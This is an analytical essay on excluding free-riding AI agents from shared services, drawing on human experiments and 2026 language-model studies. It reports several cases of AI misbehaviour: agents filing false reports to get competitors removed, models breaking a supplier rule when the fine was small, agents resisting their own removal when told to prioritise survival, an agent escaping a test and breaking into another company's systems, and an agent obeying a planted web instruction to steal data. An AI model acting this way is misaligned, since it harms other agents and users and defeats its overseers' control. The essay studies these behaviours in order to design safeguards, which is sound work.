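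This is better evidence about how to share out equipment than about deterrence. Blackledge and colleagues explain most of their results by which agents ended up armed, and suggest only as a possibility that agents changed their behaviour to avoid exclusion. But the simulation does show that an exclusion rule has to take away something that benefits the agent. In the shared knowledge base described earlier, barring an agent from checking entries would spare it work, so the rule would have to stop it from reading them.

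### Whose loss counts

The condition so far applies to an agent that earns money and wants more of it. An AI agent may instead be trying to finish a task, obtain whatever its training rewarded, or make a profit for its operator. Exclusion affects its decision only if being shut out would set back its goal and the agent knows about the rule when it decides. An agent that will finish its task in the next minute loses nothing if it is excluded from tomorrow's rounds. A new session of the same agent may be locked out tomorrow, but today's session has no reason to care unless its instructions or training gave it one.

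People are rarely indifferent to being excluded. *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021) reviews psychological experiments in which ostracism caused anger and lowered self-esteem, and in which people reacted even when a computer excluded them. It also cites an experiment by Davis and Johnson in which the threat of losing access to a group chat, and nothing else, deterred free-riding. Part of what deterred the human players may therefore have been social. The Brown experimenters limited public shame by keeping expelled players in their seats so that nobody could identify them, but being voted out would still have hurt. We should not assume that AI agents react similarly, and a loss that deterred students may be too small to deter a program that responds only to money.

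Even if the agent doesn't respond, its operator might, because an operator that loses income when its agent is locked out has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model. The deterrence condition then applies to the operator's gains and losses, which can differ from the agent's. An operator with three of the sixteen agents gets back 0.6 of every unit that one of them contributes, so it gains only 4 from a defection. With five agents, it gets back the whole unit and gains nothing from defecting. But an operator that can replace an excluded agent with a new copy loses only the cost of the replacement, which is the re-entry cost F.

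Training or selection can also change behaviour without any agent or operator weighing the threat, if agents that lose earnings are copied less often. But the selection process must count the lost earnings. Suppose a developer scores each agent on three rounds of play. Exclusion after the first round can then lower the score by at most 2 × 27 = 54, however long it lasts, and the chance of exclusion needed to make defection score worse on average is 15% instead of 3.3%. If the score covers a single round, it includes the gain of 8 from defection but none of the loss from exclusion.

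Selection can favour defectors even when everybody would be better off cooperating. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured how five production language models did in groups of six and calculated which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners. Members of a group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others. When the whole population was one group, imitation therefore favoured the model that contributed least. At the highest risk level in this calculation, groups reached their shared target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In populations larger than about seven or eight, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk. No agent could exclude another in these games. An exclusion rule would have to cancel the low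 contributor's advantage over its own group-mates. In the Brown game, that advantage is 10 a round, slightly more than the 8 it gains by not contributing.

### Whether language models respond to the size of a loss

Even when a prompt states the loss, a language-model agent may not act on it. In Huynh and colleagues' game, each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. A group of players maximising their expected earnings should contribute nothing when that probability is below one half.

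Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every probability of loss above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the probability was zero and they had nothing to protect. When asked which strategy had the higher payoff, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

When the prompt told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4, but both still gave about 20 when the risk was only 10%. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly what the calculation recommends, giving 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing at low risk, but not at zero risk. A designer who relies on the deterrence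 condition therefore needs to know what the agent's instructions tell it to maximise. Even with a stated goal, most of these models responded far more to whether there was a risk than to how large it was.

The prospect of future rounds seems to have a similarly weak effect. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, tested seven families of small open-weight models on single decisions with identical past records. Contributions in the public-goods game averaged 73.7% when the prompt said this was the final round and 73.2% when it said there was a 99% chance of another. The same change of wording raised restraint in a shared-resource game from 44% to 59%, so the models could respond to it. Contributions from agents like these might not collapse in the last round as the Brown students' did, but the agents might also pay little attention to a threat that depends on later rounds.

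Experiments with older models found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same temptation to defect. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared language models with people when the chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. As that chance increased, human cooperation rose from 9% to 27% and then 38%, while the models' average stayed between 33% and 38%. Individual models differed widely. In the tournaments reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), Google's Gemini defected more when matches were expected to be shorter, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating.

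A weak threat may even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company under a rule that required a certified one. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no penalty mentioned, ten models always obeyed and the other two usually did. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, and stayed at 100% in the other five.

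In that experiment, the fine would have fallen on the company, and nobody was excluded. But a model told that defectors face a small chance of a short exclusion can make the same kind of calculation. If the expected loss is smaller than the gain from defecting, a model that would have followed a plain instruction to contribute may decide not to. A group that cannot make the loss large enough may do better to state the rule without the odds of exclusion.

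## Knowing who defected and keeping them out

An exclusion rule can deter only if the group can tell who defected and the excluded agent stays out. The experimenters in the human studies guaranteed both. For AI agents that share a service, somebody has to build a substitute for each safeguard:

| In the laboratory | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| The computer records each contribution exactly | Logs, reports from other agents or the verdict of a monitoring program, any of which may be wrong |
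| Each player has one fixed code letter | A key, login or account, which several agents may share and some agents lack |
| An excluded player cannot return | The operator can start a new copy or open a new account, unless something makes that costly |

When defectors are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag many contributors by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents defect, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of contributors. It flags 45 defectors and 19 contributors, so about three in ten of the flagged agents are contributors. These errors barely weaken deterrence, because defecting still raises an agent's chance of exclusion from 2% to 90%. But they harm the 19 contributors and the group, which loses what those agents would have contributed.

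### When witnesses replace the record

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested whether people could manage without a shared record. Their 216 participants played in groups of four, with 10 points each per round and a marginal return of 0.5. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two people met twice in the same game, and players had no first-hand knowledge of their next group.

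Everyone played three games of six rounds each. In the basic game, players only contributed. In the gossip game, each player could also send a note about one current partner to that person's next group. In the third game, players read the notes and could then vote to exclude someone. Two votes kept that person out for one round, in which they earned nothing.

| | Average contribution in round one (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | Direction over the game |
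|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4.9 | 17.5 | Fell |
| Notes only | 6.0 | 29.8 | Fell |
| Notes and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rose |

Adding exclusion raised contributions by about 13 points over notes alone and reversed their usual decline. The 42.9 figure counts excluded players as giving nothing. Players sat out 15% of the rounds and gave about 8.4 points out of 10 in the rounds they played.

A group that can only read notes about its members has no good way to act on a bad one. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning about a free-rider may even lower contributions, because the others hold back to avoid being exploited. Exclusion lets the group remove the free-rider and keep contributing. It reduced group earnings at first because smaller groups produced less. The game with exclusion overtook the other two in earnings per group only by the sixth and final round.

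The notes were reliable. Players used more than 80% of their chances to write one, they wrote mostly about low contributors, and no group excluded its highest contributor. But the writers had little reason to lie, because they would not meet the person again in that game and gained nothing by keeping a contributor out of somebody else's group. Players also kept the same code letter throughout each game. If a free-rider could have changed letters between rounds, earlier notes would no longer have identified them.

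Language-model agents can pass on reputations in a similar way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) and tested it mainly in a donation game. A donor can give up a little of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, and no other agent sees what the donor did. The recipient then broadcasts a message about the donor to all the agents, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Later donors read these messages and consult their memories of their own encounters before deciding whether to give. All agents are instructed to pursue their own long-term payoff.

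Without messages, six of the eight models never donated, and the other two donated 8% and 36% of the time. With messages, all eight donated 60% to 100% of the time. These figures come from games with no fixed end and only five runs per model. When the game had a known last round, the models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to donate even with messages.

In ALIGN, a persistent defector loses its partners one by one, without a vote, as donors read the complaints about it and refuse to give. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never sent a message, the others donated to it less often over 30 interactions than over 8. Such an agent keeps collecting donations until the complaints spread.

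Each agent compares the messages with what it has seen, because nobody checks them centrally. In one test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. But two colluders are an easy case. An agent can check a report this way only if it has some experience with the agents involved, and almost all agents in a large population are strangers to each other.

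The wording of the reports also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Several models did worse even when they had been told. A platform that shares only a "defector" flag may therefore get less cooperation than one that also shares what the agent did.

### Reports as a weapon against competitors

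An agent that competes with others has more for itself if a competitor is excluded, a motive Feinberg's note-writers lacked. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three such settings over fifteen rounds. Agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report removed its target permanently.

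Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some ran on a model with extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others ran on an ordinary model prompted to win at all costs. Some versions of that prompt also included hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

The specially trained agents filed false reports against competitors, although neither their training nor their prompts had suggested it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that overfishing hurts every other agent on the lake, so those agents benefit from removing an overfisher, whereas agents in the other settings benefit from removing any competitor.

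A public-goods game resembles the lake scenario, because an agent that gets a contributor excluded loses its share of what that contributor would have put in. Agents should therefore have less reason to file false reports when they share a pot than when they compete for customers, though many real agents will both share and compete. Even in the lake scenario, bad actors filed false reports when prompts told them to win aggressively, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

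Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully. Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped in almost every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing any agent whose report failed the check discouraged repeat reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In the chatbot setting with specially trained bad actors, that rule did worse than chance at separating good agents from bad ones.

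The other two rules estimate how reliable each agent is as a reporter. The simpler one uses

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability score of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. When less reliable agents make reports, their scores have to add up to 2/3 to trigger one. The weakness is that an agent can raise its score with true reports and then make false ones, since two true reports make up for each false one.

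The stricter rule counts an agent's first false report as 3, its second as 6, its third as 9 and so on. A single false report lowers a new agent's score from 0.67 to 0.33, and the agent needs six valid reports to recover. After two false reports, it needs eighteen. Out of 300 reports, an agent could make 100 false ones under the simpler rule without falling below its starting score, but only nine under the stricter rule.

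The stricter rule ranked first or second among the five rules in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. Ye and Steinhardt report that when their best rule and the original rule caught the same share of bad agents, their best rule wrongly removed half the share of compliant agents that the original did. It still relies on the small model that checks the reports, and they did not test bad actors that tried to fool that model.

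The score measures how truthfully an agent accuses others, so a free-rider that reports others truthfully keeps a perfect score. Every newcomer starts at 2/3, which is high enough for its reports to trigger a check. The simulations used a fixed set of agents, and none returned under a new name. On an open platform, an agent with a ruined score could register again and return to 2/3.

### What cheap new names cost honest newcomers

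Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where people thrown out of one support group for faking an illness turned up in another under a new name. In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, new players replace some of the existing ones. Anyone can look up a name's full history, but players can drop their name and switch to a new one without penalty.

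If players could not change their names, one round of punishment would be enough to deter defection. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1, but a partner's defection in the next round lowers it by 2, so cooperating is better for anyone likely enough to still be in the game. When players can change names freely, a defector can return in the next round as a newcomer. If the group treats newcomers well, the defector keeps the gain and avoids the punishment.

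The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody. Or it could treat newcomers badly enough that no established player wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick study a version they call "paying dues," in which established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate regardless. They prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this one.

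If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays for ten rounds. Under the formula, established players must then defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. An honest newcomer earns roughly nothing in its first round, instead of 1. It later recovers about half of this by defecting against players who arrive after it, so its net loss over its whole stay is about 5% of what it would have earned under full cooperation. If players stay for only five rounds on average, the loss is 11%.

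These averages don't show how unevenly the dues fall on different agents. An honest agent that joins for one task and then leaves pays dues but never collects any, and many AI agents do this. A group that wants to serve short-lived agents therefore needs another way to discourage defectors from returning under new names.

Friedman and Resnick found that transferring something from newcomers to established members is less wasteful than restricting newcomers to low stakes. A service that gives new accounts a lower request limit makes such a transfer if it gives the spare capacity to other agents, but wastes that capacity if it leaves it idle.

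An entry fee makes newcomers' dues explicit and lets the group trust them at once. But a fee large enough to stop a rich player from defecting and re-registering may keep a poor one out. An AI agent's operator would usually pay the fee, and a large company would barely notice an amount that deters a hobbyist.

Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one name that cannot be replaced. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies a single pseudonym for them in a given community. A blind signature lets the intermediary do this without learning the pseudonym. It is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. Newcomers with such a name can expect good treatment, because everyone knows they could not come back under another one.

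Exclusion works for people because each person has one legal identity, which is hard to duplicate and risky to lend. An operator can copy an AI agent as often as it likes, so a rule of one name per agent doesn't limit how many names the operator can use. The limit has to apply to the person or company behind the agent.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Recognising an agent that identifies itself is fairly easy. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which every agent signs each request with its own private cryptographic key. The agent's identifier is computed from the matching public key, so another agent cannot claim it without the private key. The service refuses any request without a key before its own agent starts to run. In a simulation, requiring a key raised the failure rate of attackers without credentials from 20% with no defence to 100%.

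A signature shows that two requests came from the holder of the same key. It doesn't show that a new key belongs to a new agent, and a computer can generate one in a fraction of a second. Someone has to control who gets an accepted key, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody does this for many agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. Agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

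In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking agents to a legal identity, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep this link private, revealing it only to authorised parties or confirming only that a real person is responsible. Many services already do something similar. For example, an agent that logs in to a bank acts under its user's name. Other services have only a pseudonym for the user, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with other agents.

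An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Refusing every agent without one also shuts out honest agents whose operators had no way to get one, which at present could be a large share. A service could instead treat unidentified agents as poorly as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers, and reserve full access for agents with an identifier they would not want to lose.

Sometimes a group has to trace an agent that carries no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. The harmed service can see what the agent did but not whose it is. The vendor, the company that hosts the underlying model, can see which account pays for the model's responses but not what the agent does with them. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the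 attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test, but nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues' solution is to plant something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a support message. An authorised body then asks the vendor to search a few minutes of its logs for that code. This worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't try to hide. An operator who wants to hide can strip out odd codes, so the researchers also use features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. After finding a match, the vendor can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or close the account. None of this works if the operator runs the model on its own computers.

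### Choosing what to exclude

A human player who loses a vote is one person in one chair. With an AI agent, the group has to choose what exactly it is excluding:

| What the group excludes | What this catches | How an operator can get round it | Whom it can harm wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running instance | The copy that defected | Start another copy | The user whose task it was doing |
| An account | Every instance that uses the same login or key | Open another account | Other agents and users on the account |
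| An operator | All of the operator's accounts | Act through another person or company | The operator's well-behaved agents and their customers |
| Every copy of a model | All agents that run on it, whoever operates them | Modify the model or switch to another | Every other operator that uses the model |

Chan and colleagues define an instance as a model running for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools. Excluding an instance stops the damage it is doing but does its operator very little harm. Excluding a model requires knowing which model an agent runs on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model's digital fingerprint can be used to group agents that run the same release, but not to distinguish one instance from another. Changing the model changes its fingerprint, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* lists the ease of copying and modifying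 agents among the open problems for sanctions.

Arbel and colleagues explain the choice with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, even if she is the guilty one, and Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. Arbel and colleagues conclude that a sanction has to be based on the goals of those it is meant to deter.

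When ten copies of an agent work on one task for one operator, the group has to exclude all ten, because if it excludes only one, another finishes the job. But when two agents run on the same model for unrelated customers, excluding one for what the other did deters nobody, because neither is working toward the other's goal.

Excluding a whole model is usually a mistake when the operator's instructions caused the defection. If 200 operators use a model and three of them tell their agents to free-ride, a ban also excludes the 197 who did nothing wrong, while the three can switch models the same day. A ban makes more sense when the fault lies in the model, as with the specially trained model in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, which filed false reports without being told to. In that case, the ban limits the damage and gives the developer a reason to fix the model.

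Excluding an operator is the hardest penalty to escape, provided someone has verified the operator's identity. But an agent can defect against its operator's wishes. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a malicious instruction planted on a web page and starts stealing data. Excluding the operator would still encourage better safeguards, but one such incident is weak evidence that the operator meant harm.

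For most shared services, the account is probably the best unit to start with when excluding agents. The service can identify an account without an investigation, one account often covers all the copies of an agent that share an aim, and the service can decide how difficult or expensive it is to open a new one. Accounts work less well when a company runs agents for many customers through one account, because the service then needs a separate identifier for each customer to exclude one without excluding them all.

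## Who decides on exclusion, and whether AI agents will carry it out

A threat of exclusion deters only if someone will carry it out. At Brown, the other members had to do this themselves, and it cost them a fee and their share of anything the expelled player would have contributed later. The backward reasoning set out earlier implies that players who care only about their own money would never pay this in a game with a known last round, so the threat would deter nobody.

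Cinyabuguma and colleagues made voting costly to see whether people would still expel free-riders, and the players did. The threat of expulsion can work even if nobody wants to punish, as long as enough players believe that somebody might. AI agents may have no reason to believe this. If they all run on the same model with the same instruction to maximise their own score, and they know it, each can work out that no other agent would pay for a vote.

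### When voting is free

*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) shows that a known last round can make the threat of exclusion believable if voting costs nothing. In the model, one vote excludes a player for one round, after which the player may return. Contributors produce more per head in a larger group, but group size makes no difference when nobody contributes. Players also prefer being in a group of defectors to being excluded from it.

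In the Brown game with free votes and one-round exclusions, nobody contributes in round 15, so each member earns 10 in that round, however many members there are. The members therefore lose nothing by excluding someone after round 14. If an excluded agent earned nothing instead of 5, an agent that defected in round 14 would gain 8 but then be excluded and lose the 10 it would have earned in round 15, so it would do better to contribute.

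In earlier rounds, each remaining member earns 2 less while an agent that would have contributed 10 is excluded. The members exclude it anyway because they follow a strategy that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen call Banishment. Under it, a player votes against anyone who defected, voted against somebody without cause, or failed to vote against a player who deserved it. A member that withholds its vote is then excluded itself, and it doesn't save the defector, because one vote from any other member is enough.

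If voting carries a fee of 0.25, a member that votes after round 14 pays the fee and gets nothing back, and the others have no later vote in which to punish a member that refuses. Nobody votes, so defection in round 14 goes unpunished, and cooperation then breaks down in the earlier rounds too. The model also fails if members gain directly from voting. If they could seize an excluded agent's property, for example, they would exclude contributors as well.

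A small fee does less harm in a game with no known last round, because a member that skips one vote can be voted out in the next. This is a good reason not to tell agents when a shared project will end.

Even with free votes, the model has another equilibrium in which everybody defects and nobody votes. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen remove this equilibrium by assuming "a little morality", a small satisfaction from voting against a wrongdoer. If that satisfaction exceeds the fee for voting, players will vote even when they have to pay. People seem to have a similar motive. Kamei and Putterman (2015) found that most cooperators paid to report a partner who had defected, although they had nothing material to gain.

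A designer could give AI agents a substitute by rewarding each vote with slightly more than the agent gives up to cast it. The reward would have to depend on a later check that the target defected. Otherwise, agents could earn it by voting against anyone.

### What the remaining members gain

Whether voters need such a reward depends on whether removing a free-rider increases what they receive from the shared work. Suppose four agents contribute 1 each and a fifth contributes nothing. With a fixed marginal return of 0.6, as in Bonn, each member receives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, whether or not the free-rider is removed. If the platform instead triples the pot and divides it equally among the members, each receives 12 / 5 = 2.4 before the removal, and each of the remaining four receives 12 / 4 = 3.0 afterward.

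Agents may also share a supply that doesn't depend on their contributions at all, such as a service that accepts 12 requests a minute. The table shows what each remaining member receives before and after a removal, without subtracting its own contribution:

| How the benefit reaches members | Removing the one free-rider | Removing one of five contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed return of 0.6 to each member | 2.4 → 2.4 | 3.0 → 2.4 |
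| Tripled pot, divided equally | 2.4 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Fixed supply of 12, divided equally | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 3.0 |

A shared knowledge base resembles the first row, because one more reader leaves no less for the others. The experiments at Brown, Bonn and Magdeburg also used a fixed return, so many voters removed free-riders even though they gained nothing immediate by doing so.

Agents that divide a pot have a selfish reason to remove free-riders if the vote comes after the contributions and before the payout. Each contributor in the example gains 0.6 from the removal, so an agent with the deciding vote should pay any fee below 0.6, even in the last round. Holding the vote before the payout therefore solves much of the credibility problem for this kind of good.

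When agents compete for a fixed supply, removing any one of them helps everyone who stays. They gain as much by excluding a contributor as by excluding a free-rider, so they have too much reason to exclude, and the problem is preventing unprovoked exclusion. This fits the false reports against competitors in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note the same problem among firms in one market.

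Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, used a divided pot to study second-order free-riding. In their model, players form random groups and imitate strategies that earn more. Some players only contribute, some defect, and some contribute and also sanction defectors at their own expense.

When the sanction is a fine, players who impose fines always earn less than those who only contribute, because both groups benefit from the fines but only the first pays to impose them. Each time a few defectors appear, the players who impose fines become less common. Eventually too few remain to deter defection, and defectors take over.

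Exclusion can reverse this. Within any one group, plain contributors still earn more than excluders. But excluders can earn more on average across all groups, because they never share a pot with defectors, while plain contributors do unless someone else in their group excludes the defectors. With groups of five, a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and a cost of 0.1 per exclusion, Sasaki and Uchida's formula predicts that excluders earn more than plain contributors until they make up about 45% of the population. Beyond that point, most groups already have an excluder, so another one mainly adds cost.

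Excluders can even spread among defectors. A single excluder in a group with four defectors removes all four and gets back its own contribution tripled, for a net gain of 2. It pays for four exclusions, so it comes out ahead of the defectors, who earn nothing, if each exclusion costs less than 0.5. In general, with multiplier r, contribution c and group size n, Sasaki and Uchida put the limit at

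cost per exclusion < (r − 1) × c / (n − 1)

A lone player who fined the four defectors would lose 0.4 on its contribution and also pay four fees. So excluding defectors can restart cooperation when members divide a pot, even though the threat of exclusion is weak in a group that has stopped contributing.

The result depends on excluders finding defectors at low cost. If they have to pay for monitoring even when nobody is defecting, contributors who don't exclude earn more than they do, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Excluders also can't spread in a population of defectors if each can remove only one defector per round. A platform that logs every contribution spares members the cost of monitoring. But the argument also assumes that successful strategies spread, which for AI agents means that operators copy the agents that earn most. It doesn't predict how a language model will vote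 on exclusion.

### How language models vote on removing a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this in a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round, and an agent that runs short and has no savings left drops out for good. The agents talk, then write laws as short computer programs that can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings or remove a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the lake, and the ballot lists the law's immediate effects. A law takes effect if a majority votes for it.

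Rehm ran eight models from four companies, with one model playing all five agents in each run. In the main runs, the agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed about a quarter of them. Limits on catches passed 35.4% of the time. Laws whose ballot named someone for immediate removal made up 16.9% of the proposals, but 1.6% of those laws passed.

Laws that would remove someone later if a condition was met did better, at 7.1%. To find out why, Rehm took one such law from a run and had all eight models vote on it again, changing only whether the condition was already met. Approval was 8.3% when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent, and 54.7% when the removal was deferred. The voters had noticed the removal, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned it in their reasons. When voters saw the full program instead of a summary, approval fell to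 4.2% for immediate removal and 35.4% for deferred removal.

A further test separated the name from the timing:

| | Immediate removal | Deferred removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% approve | 33.0% approve |
| Ballot names nobody | 15.0% approve | 55.0% approve |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than whether the agent to be removed was named, and naming mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. When removal was deferred, adding the voter's name cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3%, while adding another agent's name cut it only from 56.1% to 50.6%. A group of agents like these would probably accept a general exclusion rule in advance more readily than it would vote out a particular member.

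These figures are poor evidence of how agents would treat a free-rider, because most of the proposed removals responded to scarcity. In the harshest version of the game, the lake could feed only four agents, so someone had to leave even if every agent behaved perfectly. A single agent's catch exceeded the whole group's sustainable share in at most 1.08% of harvests. That measure misses milder overfishing, but 98.3% of the removal laws also had no specific agent's name in their code. Under some of these laws, the agent removed was the one who had joined most recently or was last on a list.

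Many of the laws were also drastic. In the harshest game, 91 of the 118 laws that named someone on the ballot would have removed two or more members at once, often including the agent that wrote the law. Agents that voted against these laws were often refusing to remove blameless members, as a designer would want. The 1.6% figure therefore doesn't show that agents would protect a proven defector.

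Rehm came closest to testing misconduct with a note about due process. On a fixed ballot to remove one other agent, half of the voters approved without the note. With a note stating that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, approval fell by about 28 points, to 22.5%. Approval fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would not survive. The law on the ballot met none of the three conditions, so the voters who changed their minds were applying the rule correctly. Rehm did not test whether approval would rise if the agent had broken a rule and received a warning, which a designer needs to know.

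The goals agents are given also affect how they vote. Telling them to put their own survival first raised approval of removing another agent from 50% to about 63% and made them almost never accept their own removal. In the harshest game, letting the models reason at length before voting raised the pass rate of laws with a named removal from 2 in 118 to 12 in 93, and of deferred ones from 3 in 29 to 35 in 63.

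Rehm also let one agent put laws into force without a vote. In the harshest game, all 32 removal laws proposed this way took effect, compared with 5 of 147 under majority voting. Every other valid law also took effect, because there was no vote to block it. The share of runs that reached the end with nobody starving rose from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting one agent decide gets exclusions carried out, but these results don't show whether they are the right ones.

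### Agreeing on whom to remove

Agents that are willing to vote for exclusion must still agree on whom to exclude. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested only this kind of agreement, in groups of nine to twenty-five agents. In each round, every agent voted to remove one other agent and sent its vote with a short message to two others. An agent left when about two-thirds of the group voted against it. The group succeeded if it shrank to a set size before time ran out.

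No agent in this task had defected, and none gained by staying or lost by leaving. The task therefore tests whether agents can agree on a target, but not whether they punish free-riders. A group with an obvious defector might agree much faster, since every voter could see the same record.

Labels disrupted agreement. When each agent could see which model family the others belonged to, the group split into blocs along those lines. On a scale from 0 (blocs unrelated to the labels) to 1 (a perfect match), groups with true labels scored between 0.55 and 0.76, and groups without labels scored at most 0.08. The blocs followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours.

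Labels reduced the success rate by 11% in groups of nine and by 39% in groups of twelve. With twenty-five agents, no group with labels finished in time, and only 8 of 100 groups without them did. A two-thirds vote in a large group may therefore fail even when nobody objects to removing someone.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding such labels from the agents while the system that runs them keeps a record. Voters can still keep track of defectors if each agent has an identifier that stays the same from round to round, like the code letters at Brown. They don't need to know which company made the agent.

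### When the voters think alike

A majority rule protects contributors only if the voters make mistakes independently. If fifteen independent voters each have a 0.2 probability of voting against a contributor, they reach the eight votes needed for a majority about 0.4% of the time. Fifteen copies that act alike do so 20% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Copies of a model can be this similar. On Rehm's fixed ballots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, each gave the same vote in all five repetitions of every version. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model, where 0 would mean independent answers and 1 identical ones.

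Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to be wrong about the same items, with an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

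effective voters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9, the voters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. At the same correlation, fifteen would be equivalent to only 2.3, and no number of voters could exceed 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of equally accurate independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

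The pattern also holds in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A simple calculation shows what such a correlation could do to an exclusion vote. Suppose that in 39% of cases all fifteen voters share one judgement, and in the rest they judge independently. Each voter still has a 0.2 probability of voting against a contributor:

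| Votes needed to exclude | Independent voters | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 96% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 15 | 0.4% | 8.1% | 20% |
| 15 of 15 | almost 0 | 7.8% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.39, requiring a majority instead of a single vote still helps a great deal, but requiring more than a majority hardly helps further because the remaining mistakes are ones that all the voters make together. The threshold makes no difference for identical copies.

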